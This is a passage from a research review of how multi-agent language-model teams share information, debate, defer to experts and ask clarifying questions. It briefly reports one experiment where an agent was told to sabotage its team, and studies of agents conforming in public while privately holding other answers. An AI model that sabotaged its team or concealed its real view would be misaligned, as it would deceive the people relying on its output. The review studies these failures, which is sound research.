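Dissent had opposite effects on different models. When Li and colleagues instructed one agent in a GPT-4.1 group of four to argue against the others, accuracy rose from 0.233 to 0.492, but with two such agents it was 0.342. On the same kind of test, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.889 without a dissenter and 0.306 with one. A dissenter can stop a group from agreeing too early, but it can also disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts. *Uncovering hidden profiles*, a study of human teams, found that teams with a devil's advocate made better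 decisions than teams in free discussion but had more personal conflict. The majority may also overrule a correct objection, as happens in debates between agents.

### Forced disclosure

To test whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them, Li and colleagues removed the choice to share. In their forced disclosure condition, the software added all of each agent's facts to its first message, and the agents then discussed and voted as usual. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.037 to 0.926, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's rose from 0.173 to 0.982.

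Agents that are forced to disclose their facts still have to reason about them. In the evacuation task, the four opening messages would contain 32 statements, most of them repeats of the shared facts. Each agent would have to notice the four private facts, connect the river with the dam and the truck with the fire, and reject the option that looked best at first. If GPT-4.1 had been unable to do this, accuracy would have stayed low. Most of its failures must therefore have arisen earlier, because the agents did not share their private facts in time.

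The facts might have come out if agent 2 had mentioned the dam, or if agent 1 had asked whether anyone knew of a threat to the bridge. Forcing agents to disclose their facts removes the need for either step, so the experiment cannot show whether the problem was agent 2 withholding its fact or agent 1 failing to ask.

It also brings out every fact before the group has settled on an option. In an ordinary discussion, a fact may come up after three agents have agreed, and they may give it too little weight. A second experiment suggests that this happens with some models. Li and colleagues added a secretary, an agent that summarised in each round what the others had disclosed. Accuracy rose only to 0.241 with GPT-4.1 but to 0.713 with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Because a secretary cannot report a fact that nobody has mentioned, either agents in the Gemini groups had ignored some of the private facts others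 disclosed, or the summaries encouraged agents to add what was missing. Counting the private facts mentioned in each transcript would show which explanation is right.

### A two-stage exchange protocol

Forced disclosure is impractical when agents have read thousands of pages, so Li and colleagues also tried a lighter remedy. Their protocol has two stages:

1. In the exchange stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that it considers relevant to the decision. It also gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
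2. In the decision stage, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, and then votes.

The protocol doesn't tell agents that their information differs. On the same 18 tasks, it raised accuracy from 0.037 to 0.800 with GPT-4.1, from 0.173 to 0.727 with Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 0.043 to 0.743 with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

The task design probably explains part of this success. In the evacuation task, and in the generated tasks that make up most of the benchmark, each agent has exactly one private fact. A request for one or two facts can therefore cover everything private that an agent has.

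An agent still has to pick the right fact from its list, but the small number of facts makes this easier. If the quota applies to each round, four agents can state eight to sixteen facts in two rounds. The evacuation task contains only eleven facts, and the example that GPT-4.1 followed when writing new tasks contains eight. Agents that avoid repeating each other would soon run out of shared facts and get to the private ones.

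Asking for a reason against the leading option helps even more directly. The shared facts favour the decoy, and the design rules required GPT-4.1 to put the evidence against it in the private facts. If West City is leading, the agent that knows about the dam has an obvious objection, which is the fact the group needs.

The protocol may work less well when each member has a lot of private information. The students in 1985 had six private items each, and a coding agent may have hundreds after reading a few files. To test this, researchers could give each agent ten private facts, only one of which matters, and keep the quota at one or two. If accuracy stayed near 0.8, the agents would be choosing well. If it fell sharply, the earlier accuracy had depended largely on each agent having few facts to choose from.

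### Three different baselines

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline score for ordinary discussion, which differs widely between sets of tasks in Li and colleagues' work.

| Model | 3 tasks | All 65 tasks | 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.233 | about 0.34 | 0.037 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.889 | 0.550 | 0.173 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.667 | 0.394 | 0.043 |

The figure of 0.34 is an average of GPT-4.1's scores on the tasks for three and four agents, weighted by the number of tasks.

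The set of 18 consists of the three handwritten tasks and 15 others that the researchers drew at random. An unusually hard draw could explain at most part of the difference. If Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 0.667 on the three handwritten tasks and failed all the others, its average over the 18 tasks would still be 0.111, well above 0.043. If the three tasks are the same in both experiments, something else about the discussions must have changed, perhaps the number of rounds.

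When measured from the scores on all 65 tasks, the protocol's gain is still large for GPT-4.1, whose accuracy rises from about 0.34 to 0.800. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the gain shrinks to 0.177, with accuracy rising from 0.550 to 0.727. The conclusion from forced disclosure is safer, because accuracies of 0.926 and 0.982 are far above any baseline on the larger sets.

### Consilience: choosing who speaks and when to stop

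The exchange protocol is the same for every group, whatever its members have said so far. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (August 2026) present a more flexible system in which a controller decides after each message what kind of contribution the group needs next. Only one agent speaks in each round.

Before each decision, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The software combines these reports with an analysis of the latest message and calculates a score for the state of the discussion:

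J = α₁H + α₂D + α₃R − α₄G + α₅C + α₆P

H measures the group's uncertainty, and D measures the disagreement between its members. R is high if the last message repeated earlier ones, and G is high if it added relevant evidence. C is the length of the discussion so far, and the α values are fixed weights. P is a penalty for premature consensus, which applies early in the discussion if the group gives one option a probability above 0.70 even though the last message added little evidence. A lower J indicates a better discussion.

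The controller can ask an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement or provide new evidence, and it can ask an agent that has spoken little to contribute a fact. Requests about disagreement go to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, and requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least. The discussion ends when it reaches a fixed limit or meets a stopping rule, and some versions of the controller can also call a vote. The simplest version follows fixed rules and calls a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one option is clearly ahead, disagreement is low and there is no sign of premature consensus. Other versions use a small neural network or a language model to choose the request.

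Babu and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee about these choices. From the same point in the discussion, the software tries out every request and calculates the J that each would produce. The regret of a request is its J minus the lowest J available. In a set of n earlier discussions, the researchers record the regret of the controller's choice at a given round and take the k-th smallest as a threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 99 discussions and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. If the new discussion is statistically like the earlier ones, the regret of the controller's next choice will be at or below the threshold with a probability of at least 90%. If the regret is above the threshold, the software replaces the choice with the request that has the lowest regret.

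Babu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers one step and the score J, not the whole discussion or the correctness of the final answer. They also note that replacing a request may make later rounds differ from the earlier discussions, which would weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also has limited practical value because the software has to try every request to calculate the regret, so it could simply choose the best one each time.

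The accuracy results are impressive even without this step. On HiddenBench, groups of agents with fixed turns averaged 0.285 across 15 open models, single agents with all the facts averaged 0.731, and groups with the rule-based controller averaged 0.843. The problem persisted in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model and one of the two newest tested, which scored 0.431 with fixed turns and 0.954 with all the facts. With the rule-based controller, it solved every task.

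Adding the guarantee seems to have changed little. Across the 12 models tested both ways, the rule-based controller averaged about 0.83 with it and 0.82 without it. This comparison is uncertain because the two sets of scores may not cover the same tasks. The scores with the guarantee are consistent with 45 trials per model, and the scores without it are consistent with 195.

A more important difference from HiddenBench is that Babu and colleagues' instructions list each agent's private facts under a heading that says only that agent can see them. The agent doesn't have to work out which of its facts the others lack, which is the main difficulty in the original tasks. When the controller asks for something new, the agent can read out the item under that heading. The scores for fixed turns come from the earlier baseline, so some of the gain may be due to the heading. Running fixed turns with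 the same instructions would show how much the controller adds.

The researchers' own tests suggest that what the controller asks for matters more than who answers. Averaged over the controllers, accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the request directed at quiet agents, by 3.8 points without the request for new evidence, and by only 1.2 points without the challenge to the leading option. Choosing the speaker had little advantage over taking turns.

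Stopping early lowered the success rate. In a test with the model Qwen3-8B, in which the software picked at random among acceptable requests, the rule-based controller stopped after an average of 3.24 rounds and succeeded in 64.5% of trials. A controller that ran for an average of 9.54 rounds succeeded in 82.75%. Only one agent speaks per round, so a group of four that stops after three rounds has not heard from every agent.

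Babu and colleagues also generated a set of travel-planning tasks, in which the best plan depends on adding up the travellers' likes and dislikes. Agents taking fixed turns averaged 0.498 and those with the best controller averaged 0.668, a much smaller gain than on HiddenBench. Agents given all the facts averaged only 0.366. Having the facts in one context was clearly not enough for these tasks, because the agents also had trouble weighing them.

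### Silo-Bench: when the facts arrive and the answer is still wrong

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the same difficulty. It is a benchmark that tests whether agents can compute an answer from data spread across a team. In one task, each agent receives part of a list of numbers, and the team has to find the largest number in the whole list. In harder tasks, the agents have to sort the list or multiply matrices. The benchmark has 30 tasks, for teams of 2 to 100 agents. Liu and colleagues ran it with three open models and three ways of communicating: direct messages, broadcasts and shared files.

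DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average success rate of 36.9%, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B 8.2%. Larger teams did worse here too. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. But the amount of data grows with the team, so the problems also get harder. On the easiest group of tasks, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent given all the data for a two-agent team succeeded 96.7% of the time, but its rate fell to 20% when given all the data for a 100-agent team. GPT-OSS-120B teams of those sizes succeeded 82% and 10% of the time.

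Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it into a correct answer, which is almost the opposite of the forced-disclosure result for GPT-4.1. Their analysis of about 300 runs only partly supports this. In 86 runs, agents received all the data and still made an error, such as answering 619 when the total was 620. But in 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough teammates, a failure to collect information much like the early agreement in HiddenBench. One agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 others.

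The two benchmarks also differ in how easily an agent can tell that its information matters. In Silo-Bench, an agent with one part of a list can easily see that the team needs its numbers, while in the evacuation task, an agent that has learned about a dam has to work out that this matters and that nobody else has mentioned it. Forced disclosure would help much less in Silo-Bench, because sorting a long list remains hard after agents share their data, whereas the evacuation task then takes only a few steps of elimination. On the hardest Silo-Bench tasks, teams did worse when one agent took on the role of collecting everyone's data, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the amount that agent then had to process.

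## Debates in which correct answers and corrections are disregarded

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Developers hope that one agent will catch another's mistake, but for that to happen, agents have to judge which peers to believe. An agent may disregard a peer that is right, which is ignored input, or give up its own correct answer because its peers disagree. Ignored input made up only 1.9% of the labels in Cemri and colleagues' collection, but those teams mostly divided up work, while debaters mainly respond to each other.

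### How a debate works

The usual procedure, as Wynn, Satija and Hadfield describe it in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), has three steps:

1. Each agent i answers the question q on its own and gives its reasons. Call this response gᵢ(0).
2. In every later round t, agent i receives q, its own last response gᵢ(t − 1) and the last responses of all the other agents. It then writes a new response, gᵢ(t), in which it may keep or change its answer.
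3. After the final round, the software takes the answer that most agents give.

Agents in a debate see each other's reasons as well as their answers, so one agent with a good argument could in principle persuade all the others. But if the agents mainly follow the number of peers who agree, the debate only strengthens the initial majority.

### How Pitre and colleagues labelled 3,211 failed debates

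In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected debates on eight sets of questions. The subjects include finance, medicine, ethics and programming, and two of the sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, require facts from several documents. Most teams had three, five or seven agents and debated for up to five rounds. From the second round on, each agent saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence. A debate usually ended when all the agents agreed, and if they never did, a moderator chose an answer. Some teams instead had a supervisor that asked questions during the debate and could make the final decision.

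The agents ran on seven open-weight models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Most are small or mid-sized, and none is close to the strongest models of October 2026, when the study appeared. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and Pitre and colleagues studied the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

Language models did most of the reading here, whereas experts read traces before settling on MAST's categories. The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then summarised what went wrong in each trace and suggested three to eight short tags, such as "ignored evidence". Software merged tags with nearly the same meaning, and the model sorted them into the categories. When leftover tags formed a cluster, another model decided whether the list needed a new label. The final list has 26 labels under the six categories, and a trace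 can have any number of them.

Three people checked the labels by annotating each of 200 failed traces. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these descriptions fitted one of the narrower labels. They then chose labels from the list. The overlap between annotators (the labels they shared divided by all the labels any of them chose) was 0.73 for the narrower labels and 0.82 for the broad categories. Against the agreed human labels, the automatic labels had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.84 and 0.91 respectively.

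This check is more thorough than the one behind MAST, but unlike Cohen's kappa, these measures don't correct for chance agreement. The sample also has too few examples of the rarest labels to test them.

### Many failed corrections, little withholding

| Category | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 3,046 | 94.9% |
| Consensus and decision | 2,677 | 83.4% |
| Coordination | 1,702 | 53.0% |
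| Use of tools and evidence | 1,430 | 44.5% |
| Reasoning and understanding of the task | 1,390 | 43.3% |
| Communication | 456 | 14.2% |

The first figure largely reflects the debate format. A debate normally went past the first round only if the agents had not all agreed, so if it then ended with a wrong answer, the group had almost by definition failed to correct itself. The narrower labels are more informative. In 62.1% of the failed debates, the agents kept a mistaken interpretation after someone had offered a correction or an alternative. In 59.6%, they reached premature consensus.

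Poor information sharing appears in only 29 traces (0.9%), probably because debaters mostly receive the same question and material, so they have few private facts to withhold. In HiddenBench, where every agent had a private fact, the agents never shared many of those facts.

Two other labels may include some withholding. One covers evidence that agents ignored or did not share (300 traces), and the other covers problems with roles and with access to information (393 traces). Even if all of these traces were cases of withholding and no trace had two of the labels, the total would be 722, or 22% of the failed debates.

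In some teams with assigned roles, only certain agents, such as an "evidence reader", received the source passages, which could make it harder for the other agents to get evidence. These teams answered 40.5% of the MuSiQue questions correctly on average, compared with 51% for teams whose agents could all consult evidence. On HotpotQA, the averages were 72% and 76%. The gaps may have arisen because agents had to pass evidence on in messages, although the agents' instructions also differed.

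### Errors in debates that ended well

Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 debates that took more than one round and ended with the right answer. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones. Persistent wrong framing appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures, and premature consensus appeared in 20% of successes and 71% of failures. The researchers conclude that success depends less on avoiding mistakes than on recovering from them.

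That seems plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The model was told which debates had failed and had to explain why, but it labelled the successful ones without being told the outcome. A group is also unlikely to reach the right answer while holding on to a seriously wrong interpretation, so that label would be rare among successes whatever caused them.

A smaller set of debates allows a fairer comparison. For their early-warning model, Pitre and colleagues chose 152 questions that one team had answered correctly and another incorrectly. The annotator, which was not told which debates had ended correctly, found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Agents that agree too early are evidently often right. When all the agents gave the same answer in the first round, that answer was correct 82% of the time.

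### What happens to a correct minority

The debates also show how often discussion changed the majority's initial answer. The table gives percentages of all debates, including successful ones, on six sets of questions. A correct minority "prevails" if the majority was wrong at first and the final answer is right.

| Questions | Majority goes from wrong to right | Majority goes from right to wrong | Correct minority prevails | Correct minority suppressed |
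|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 12.83 | 2.00 | 6.17 | 16.33 |
| HotpotQA | 24.92 | 4.83 | 9.92 | 12.33 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.21 | 1.42 | 7.00 | 9.17 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 56.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.77 |
| MuSiQue | 16.25 | 1.75 | 6.42 | 15.17 |
| Ethics | 3.25 | 12.25 | 1.88 | 28.75 |
| All | 20.73 | 3.62 | 5.78 | 13.50 |

A correct minority changed the outcome in 5.78% of debates, and the group suppressed it in 13.50%, so it prevailed only about three times in ten. The rate was about 41% in teams of three and about 12% in teams of seven. Some of that decline is reasonable, since an agent is more likely to be mistaken when six others contradict it than when two do.

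Debate still improved accuracy overall. The initial majority was right in 38.7% of debates, and the final answer was right in 55.8%. Much of this gain comes from MedQA, where the initial majority was almost never right but the final answer was right 63% of the time. Hardly any of the MedQA debates that overturned a wrong majority began with a minority of agents who had the right answer. It seems more likely that the software failed to record or score many of the first answers properly than that agents found so many right answers through discussion. On the other five sets, accuracy rose from about 45% to 54% on average. On ethics questions, debate lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 61.5%.

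### Retrieval, team size, roles and supervisors

Pitre and colleagues compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one design choice. Retrieval, which lets agents consult relevant documents, had by far the largest effect. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, it reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. It also made premature consensus and wrong framing less common, perhaps because agents could check claims against documents instead of relying only on each other.

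Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they more often suppressed correct minorities and failed to recover after an agent answered "unknown". With a supervisor, the group switched back and forth between answers less, but its final answer was not correct more often. Assigned roles had no detectable effect.

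Pitre and colleagues also report that teams running on a single model had more trouble correcting errors than mixed teams. But the two kinds of team answered different questions, so this difference may have nothing to do with the models.

### A model that warns of errors one round ahead

If the failures develop over several rounds, software might detect them early enough to intervene. Pitre and colleagues used the 304 matched debates to train a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict after each round whether a particular error will begin in the next one. Its 40 inputs exclude the text of the messages and describe only the agents' answers and confidence, such as the size of the majority, the number of agents that have just changed their answers and whether any have switched back.

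| Error | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Accuracy without any warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Failed recovery after "unknown" | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

Accuracy here refers to predictions of the error, not to answers. Pitre and colleagues describe the recall as very high in their introduction, but the model misses more than a quarter of the errors. Its best result is the least impressive, because an agent's "unknown" is an obvious sign of trouble. A rule that warns whenever an agent answers "unknown" has a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.92, which is about as good overall.

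For premature consensus, the model clearly improves on simple rules. A rule that warns whenever agents disagree catches 97% of cases, but fewer than half of its warnings are right. The labels for premature consensus are somewhat uncertain, since two rounds of automatic annotation agreed with a kappa of only 0.62. The researchers did not test what happens when software acts on the warnings. Premature consensus was about as common in correct debates as in incorrect ones, so interrupting it would sometimes disturb a group that was about to get the answer right.

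### Agents that give up correct answers

A group can suppress a correct minority only if the majority disregards it, but the minority often gives in as well. Wynn and colleagues studied this with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). They formed ten different teams of three and compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three datasets, in five trials.

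Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and dataset. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten teams did worse. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, six of the ten teams improved, and a team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Debate may work better for maths because an agent can check a peer's calculation step by step, whereas it is harder to prove which common-sense answer is best.

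Wynn and colleagues found that more agents changed from a correct answer to an incorrect one than the other way round. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Telling agents that they would receive a payoff for correct answers and should maximise it did not significantly reduce changes from correct to incorrect answers, and in many cases there were more of them.

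*Debate or Vote* (2025) found no general tendency for discussion to move agents towards the truth. The average accuracy of agents running on Qwen2.5-7B changed little over five rounds on most datasets. It fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA. The paper models debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current one. Under this model, agents may change their minds often, but the gains and losses cancel out on average.

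An agent may change its answer without being persuaded. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked open-weight models to name, for example, the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%.

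The researchers then decoded the model's internal activity into words as it began its new answer, looking for the intermediate step, Spain, which nobody had written down. In three of the four models, agents that had switched to the peers' answer still represented the original country much more often than an unrelated one. The exception, Llama, also did so when the researchers hid its first answer. Ni and Zou avoid calling this a belief, but a count of agents that have changed sides may still overstate how far the group agrees.

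Hiding the first answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in more often, 89% of the time. Developers who shorten an agent's context between rounds might therefore want to keep its own earlier answers.

### When voiced dissent can rescue a group

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, distinguish an agent that only goes along with the majority from one that adopts its answer. They describe a debate with three rates:

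- c is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the probability that an agent that does this also adopts the answer privately.
- γ is the net rate at which openly stated disagreement leads agents to the right answer.

Suppose that nearly all the agents are wrong. In each round, the small group that is right grows or shrinks by the factor

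Λ = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The term ca is the loss from agents that adopt the majority's answer, and (1 − c)γ is the gain from those that state their disagreement. The correct minority grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, so c must be below c* = γ/(γ + a). For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so the group can recover only if agents state their disagreement more than about 45% of the time.

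Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models in August and September 2026. After each public answer, they asked the agent the same question in a separate query and told it nobody would see the reply. In most of the tests, discussion helped less the further c was above c*. Instructions to answer honestly lowered c and made discussion more helpful. Models that reason before answering stated their disagreement more often but also adopted the majority's answer more readily. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful.

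The researchers also controlled c directly in four models. When agents always had to state the majority's answer, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. When they never withheld dissent, only GPT-4o-mini did better. The other three models, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in private as in public. Telling these models to speak up is unlikely to help much, because the agents already agree with the majority.

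### How much weight a lone agent deserves

Giving in is sometimes the right decision. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. Agent A is right 80% of the time, and agents B and C are each right 60% of the time. A says yes, while B and C say no. There are two ways this can happen:

- A is right and both others are wrong: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128
- A is wrong and both others are right: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072

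The probability that A is right is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.072) = 0.64, so a majority vote chooses the less likely answer. Over all questions, the vote would be right 74.4% of the time, less often than A alone.

The general rule is to weight each agent by its odds of being right. A's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and B and C each have odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds of agents on the same side multiply, so B and C together have 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, less than A's 4. Three such agents would still fall short at 3.375, but four would outweigh A at about 5.06. If A, B and C were equally reliable, the majority would be more likely to be right whenever each agent was right more than half the time.

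The calculation changes if B and C run on the same model and make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, they always give the same answer, so C's answer adds no evidence. The two probabilities become 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so A is right 73% of the time. Adding more copies of B doesn't change this probability, even though more agents then disagree with A.

Using models from different companies reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored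 90.5%.

Agents in a real debate also don't know how reliable the other agents are, and stated confidence is a poor guide. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, stated confidence rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was correct and by 10.5 points when it was incorrect. It finished at about 90 out of 100 in both cases.

### Teams that do not use their expert

Even when agents know which teammate to trust, they may give its views too little weight. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this with exercises from research on human teams. In one exercise, NASA Moon Survival, a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the moon. The team's error is the sum of the absolute differences between its rank for each item and NASA's. One of the four agents received NASA's reasoning about every item. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both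 from 2024.

After four rounds of discussion, the teams' error was 79% higher than the expert's. When the researchers told the team who the expert was and instructed the others to defer to it, the team's error was 82% higher than the expert's. In a similar exercise about survival at sea, the corresponding figures were 56% and 59%. Naming the expert seemed to help somewhat in a version of the student president task, where the gap between the teams' error and the expert's fell from 99% to 74%.

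The transcripts suggest that the agents preferred to compromise. In one, the team wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon and that their spacesuits already controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams did worse when agents proposed more compromises and better when they deferred to the expert, at least in the moon and president tasks. The gap between team and expert also grew as teams went from two agents to eight.

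This habit does make a team harder to mislead than one that always defers to whoever claims expertise. When the researchers gave an agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, performance hardly suffered.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

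| | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 86.0 | 76.0 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 63.0 |
| Best single model | 86.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 73.5 |
| Team told who is strongest on each problem | 86.0 | 83.0 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 75.0 |
| At least one agent correct | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's headline result is that teams fall short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%. These figures compare the first row with the last. A team could match the last row only by always knowing which agent was right. The teams scored only half a point to two points below the best single model on four benchmarks, and with 100 problems per benchmark, such differences could be due to chance. The gap was large only on MATH-500. Teams that knew which agent was strongest on each problem beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. The evidence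 that teams waste an expert's knowledge is therefore much stronger for the older models in the survival exercises than for the newer models.

### Deciding when to overrule the majority

If agents don't weigh each other's answers properly, software could do it for them after the debate. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran debates between three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. In 39.1% of cases, the agents finished two against one, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of these splits. That is close to the 25% expected from three independent agents that are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't mean the majority vote was a bad rule. The hard part is finding the splits in which the majority is wrong.

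He and colleagues first asked a language model to read the debates and decide, but this gave worse results than the plain vote. They suspect that the model shared the debaters' mistakes. They then trained a small classifier on 22 features of each debate, such as whether the lone agent had kept its position and whether either side had introduced new arguments. When this classifier overturned a vote, it was right 81.2% of the time. It still relies partly on a language model's judgement, because some of the features are GPT-4o's scores for the quality of each side's reasoning. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the gain, which may make the method look better than it would on new questions.

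DEAR intervenes during the debate by learning which peers each agent should take into account. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-8B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, agents gave up a correct minority answer for the majority's wrong one 41.7% of the time in ordinary debates and 18.3% of the time with DEAR. Agents in a wrong minority also accepted a correct majority more often, with the rate rising from 79.3% to 86.7%, so DEAR did not simply make agents less likely to change their answers. Accuracy increased from 68.8% to 80.8%. On GSM8K, both rates improved even more, but accuracy rose only from 93.5% to 94.0% because ordinary debates already got most of the problems right.

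## Adding clarifying questions when one agent hands work to another

Agents in a debate all answer the same question, so each can check the others' work. When agents divide up a task, each usually builds on the message it receives, so one mistake at a handoff can spoil all the later work. A well-placed question could stop the error there. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small module that reads each message before delivery and decides whether to ask a question, what to ask, which agent to ask and how to word it. They introduced it in October 2025 and presented the final version in *AgentAsk* (2026) at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

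### Earlier questions in ChatDev

The idea dates back at least to *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated software company. For each subtask, an instructor agent tells an assistant agent what to do. Qian, Liu and colleagues noticed that the assistant often wrote incomplete or unusable code when its instructions were vague. Their remedy, communicative dehallucination, has the assistant ask for details before it answers, such as the exact name of an external library and the class it needs from that library. The instructor replies, the assistant improves the code, and the two move on to the next detail.

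Of the programs ChatDev wrote, 88% compiled and ran, compared with 41% for MetaGPT and 36% for GPT-Engineer, which uses a single agent. But ChatDev also divides the work into phases and tests the code, so these scores don't show how much the questions helped. The method also didn't ensure that agents asked questions, since some ChatDev runs in Cemri and colleagues' dataset are labeled as failures to ask.

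ChatDev relies on the assistant to notice that it lacks a detail. AgentAsk uses a separate, dedicated model for this.

### Four kinds of handoff error

Lin and colleagues labelled the messages between agents in 824 logs and sorted the errors into four types. They then measured how often a single question from AgentAsk resolved an error of each type.

| Type | What goes wrong | Share of errors | Resolved by one question |
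|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message omits a needed detail | 29.1% | 72.5% |
| Signal corruption | The message contains a wrong value, unit or structure | 36.8% | 69.1% |
| Referential drift | Agents use a name or symbol for different things | 27.3% | 56.4% |
| Capability gap | The agent lacks the skill for the step | 6.8% | 44.8% |

In the example of a data gap, an agent plans a function that extends a text into a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. The plan looks up the first character without allowing for an empty text, which would crash the program. AgentAsk asks whether the function should handle empty text explicitly, and the agent adds a check.

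In one example of signal corruption, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculates Tuesday's reading as a quarter of the whole book and reports that 50 pages are left. AgentAsk asks whether the quarter refers to the remainder, and the agent corrects its answer to 60.

Referential drift occurs in a problem about a two-round egg hunt, in which Tank collects 20 fewer eggs in the second round than in the first. The agent loses track of whose total it is using and subtracts 20 from Emma's first-round total instead of Tank's. From that equation, the next agent would calculate that the other six people found 200 eggs. After AgentAsk has the agent confirm what each symbol means, the answer is 220.

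In the capability-gap example, an "Economist" agent is asked how much a 100-metre tree will grow in two years if it grows by 10% a year. The agent answers "2 years". AgentAsk suggests passing the problem to an engineering agent, which calculates 21 metres.

In all four cases, the original problem contained the information needed for the right answer. The questions led an agent to recheck something it had misread or left out, rather than bringing out a private fact, as a question about the dam would have done in the evacuation task. Some questions nearly gave away the answer. AgentAsk therefore partly reviews the agents' work, phrasing its corrections as questions.

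### How the module learns to ask

Lin and colleagues train AgentAsk in three steps:

1. A stronger model reads handoffs from old logs. For each one, it either records that no question is necessary or gives the type of error, the agent to ask and a short question.
2. A small model learns to imitate these decisions. The main version uses Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters.
3. The small model then practises in live runs, and reinforcement learning makes the decisions that score well more likely.

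The third step matters because imitation alone can't teach the module what a question costs or whether it helps later in the run. After each handoff, the module receives a score:

r = αe − λ max(c − 1, 0) + f

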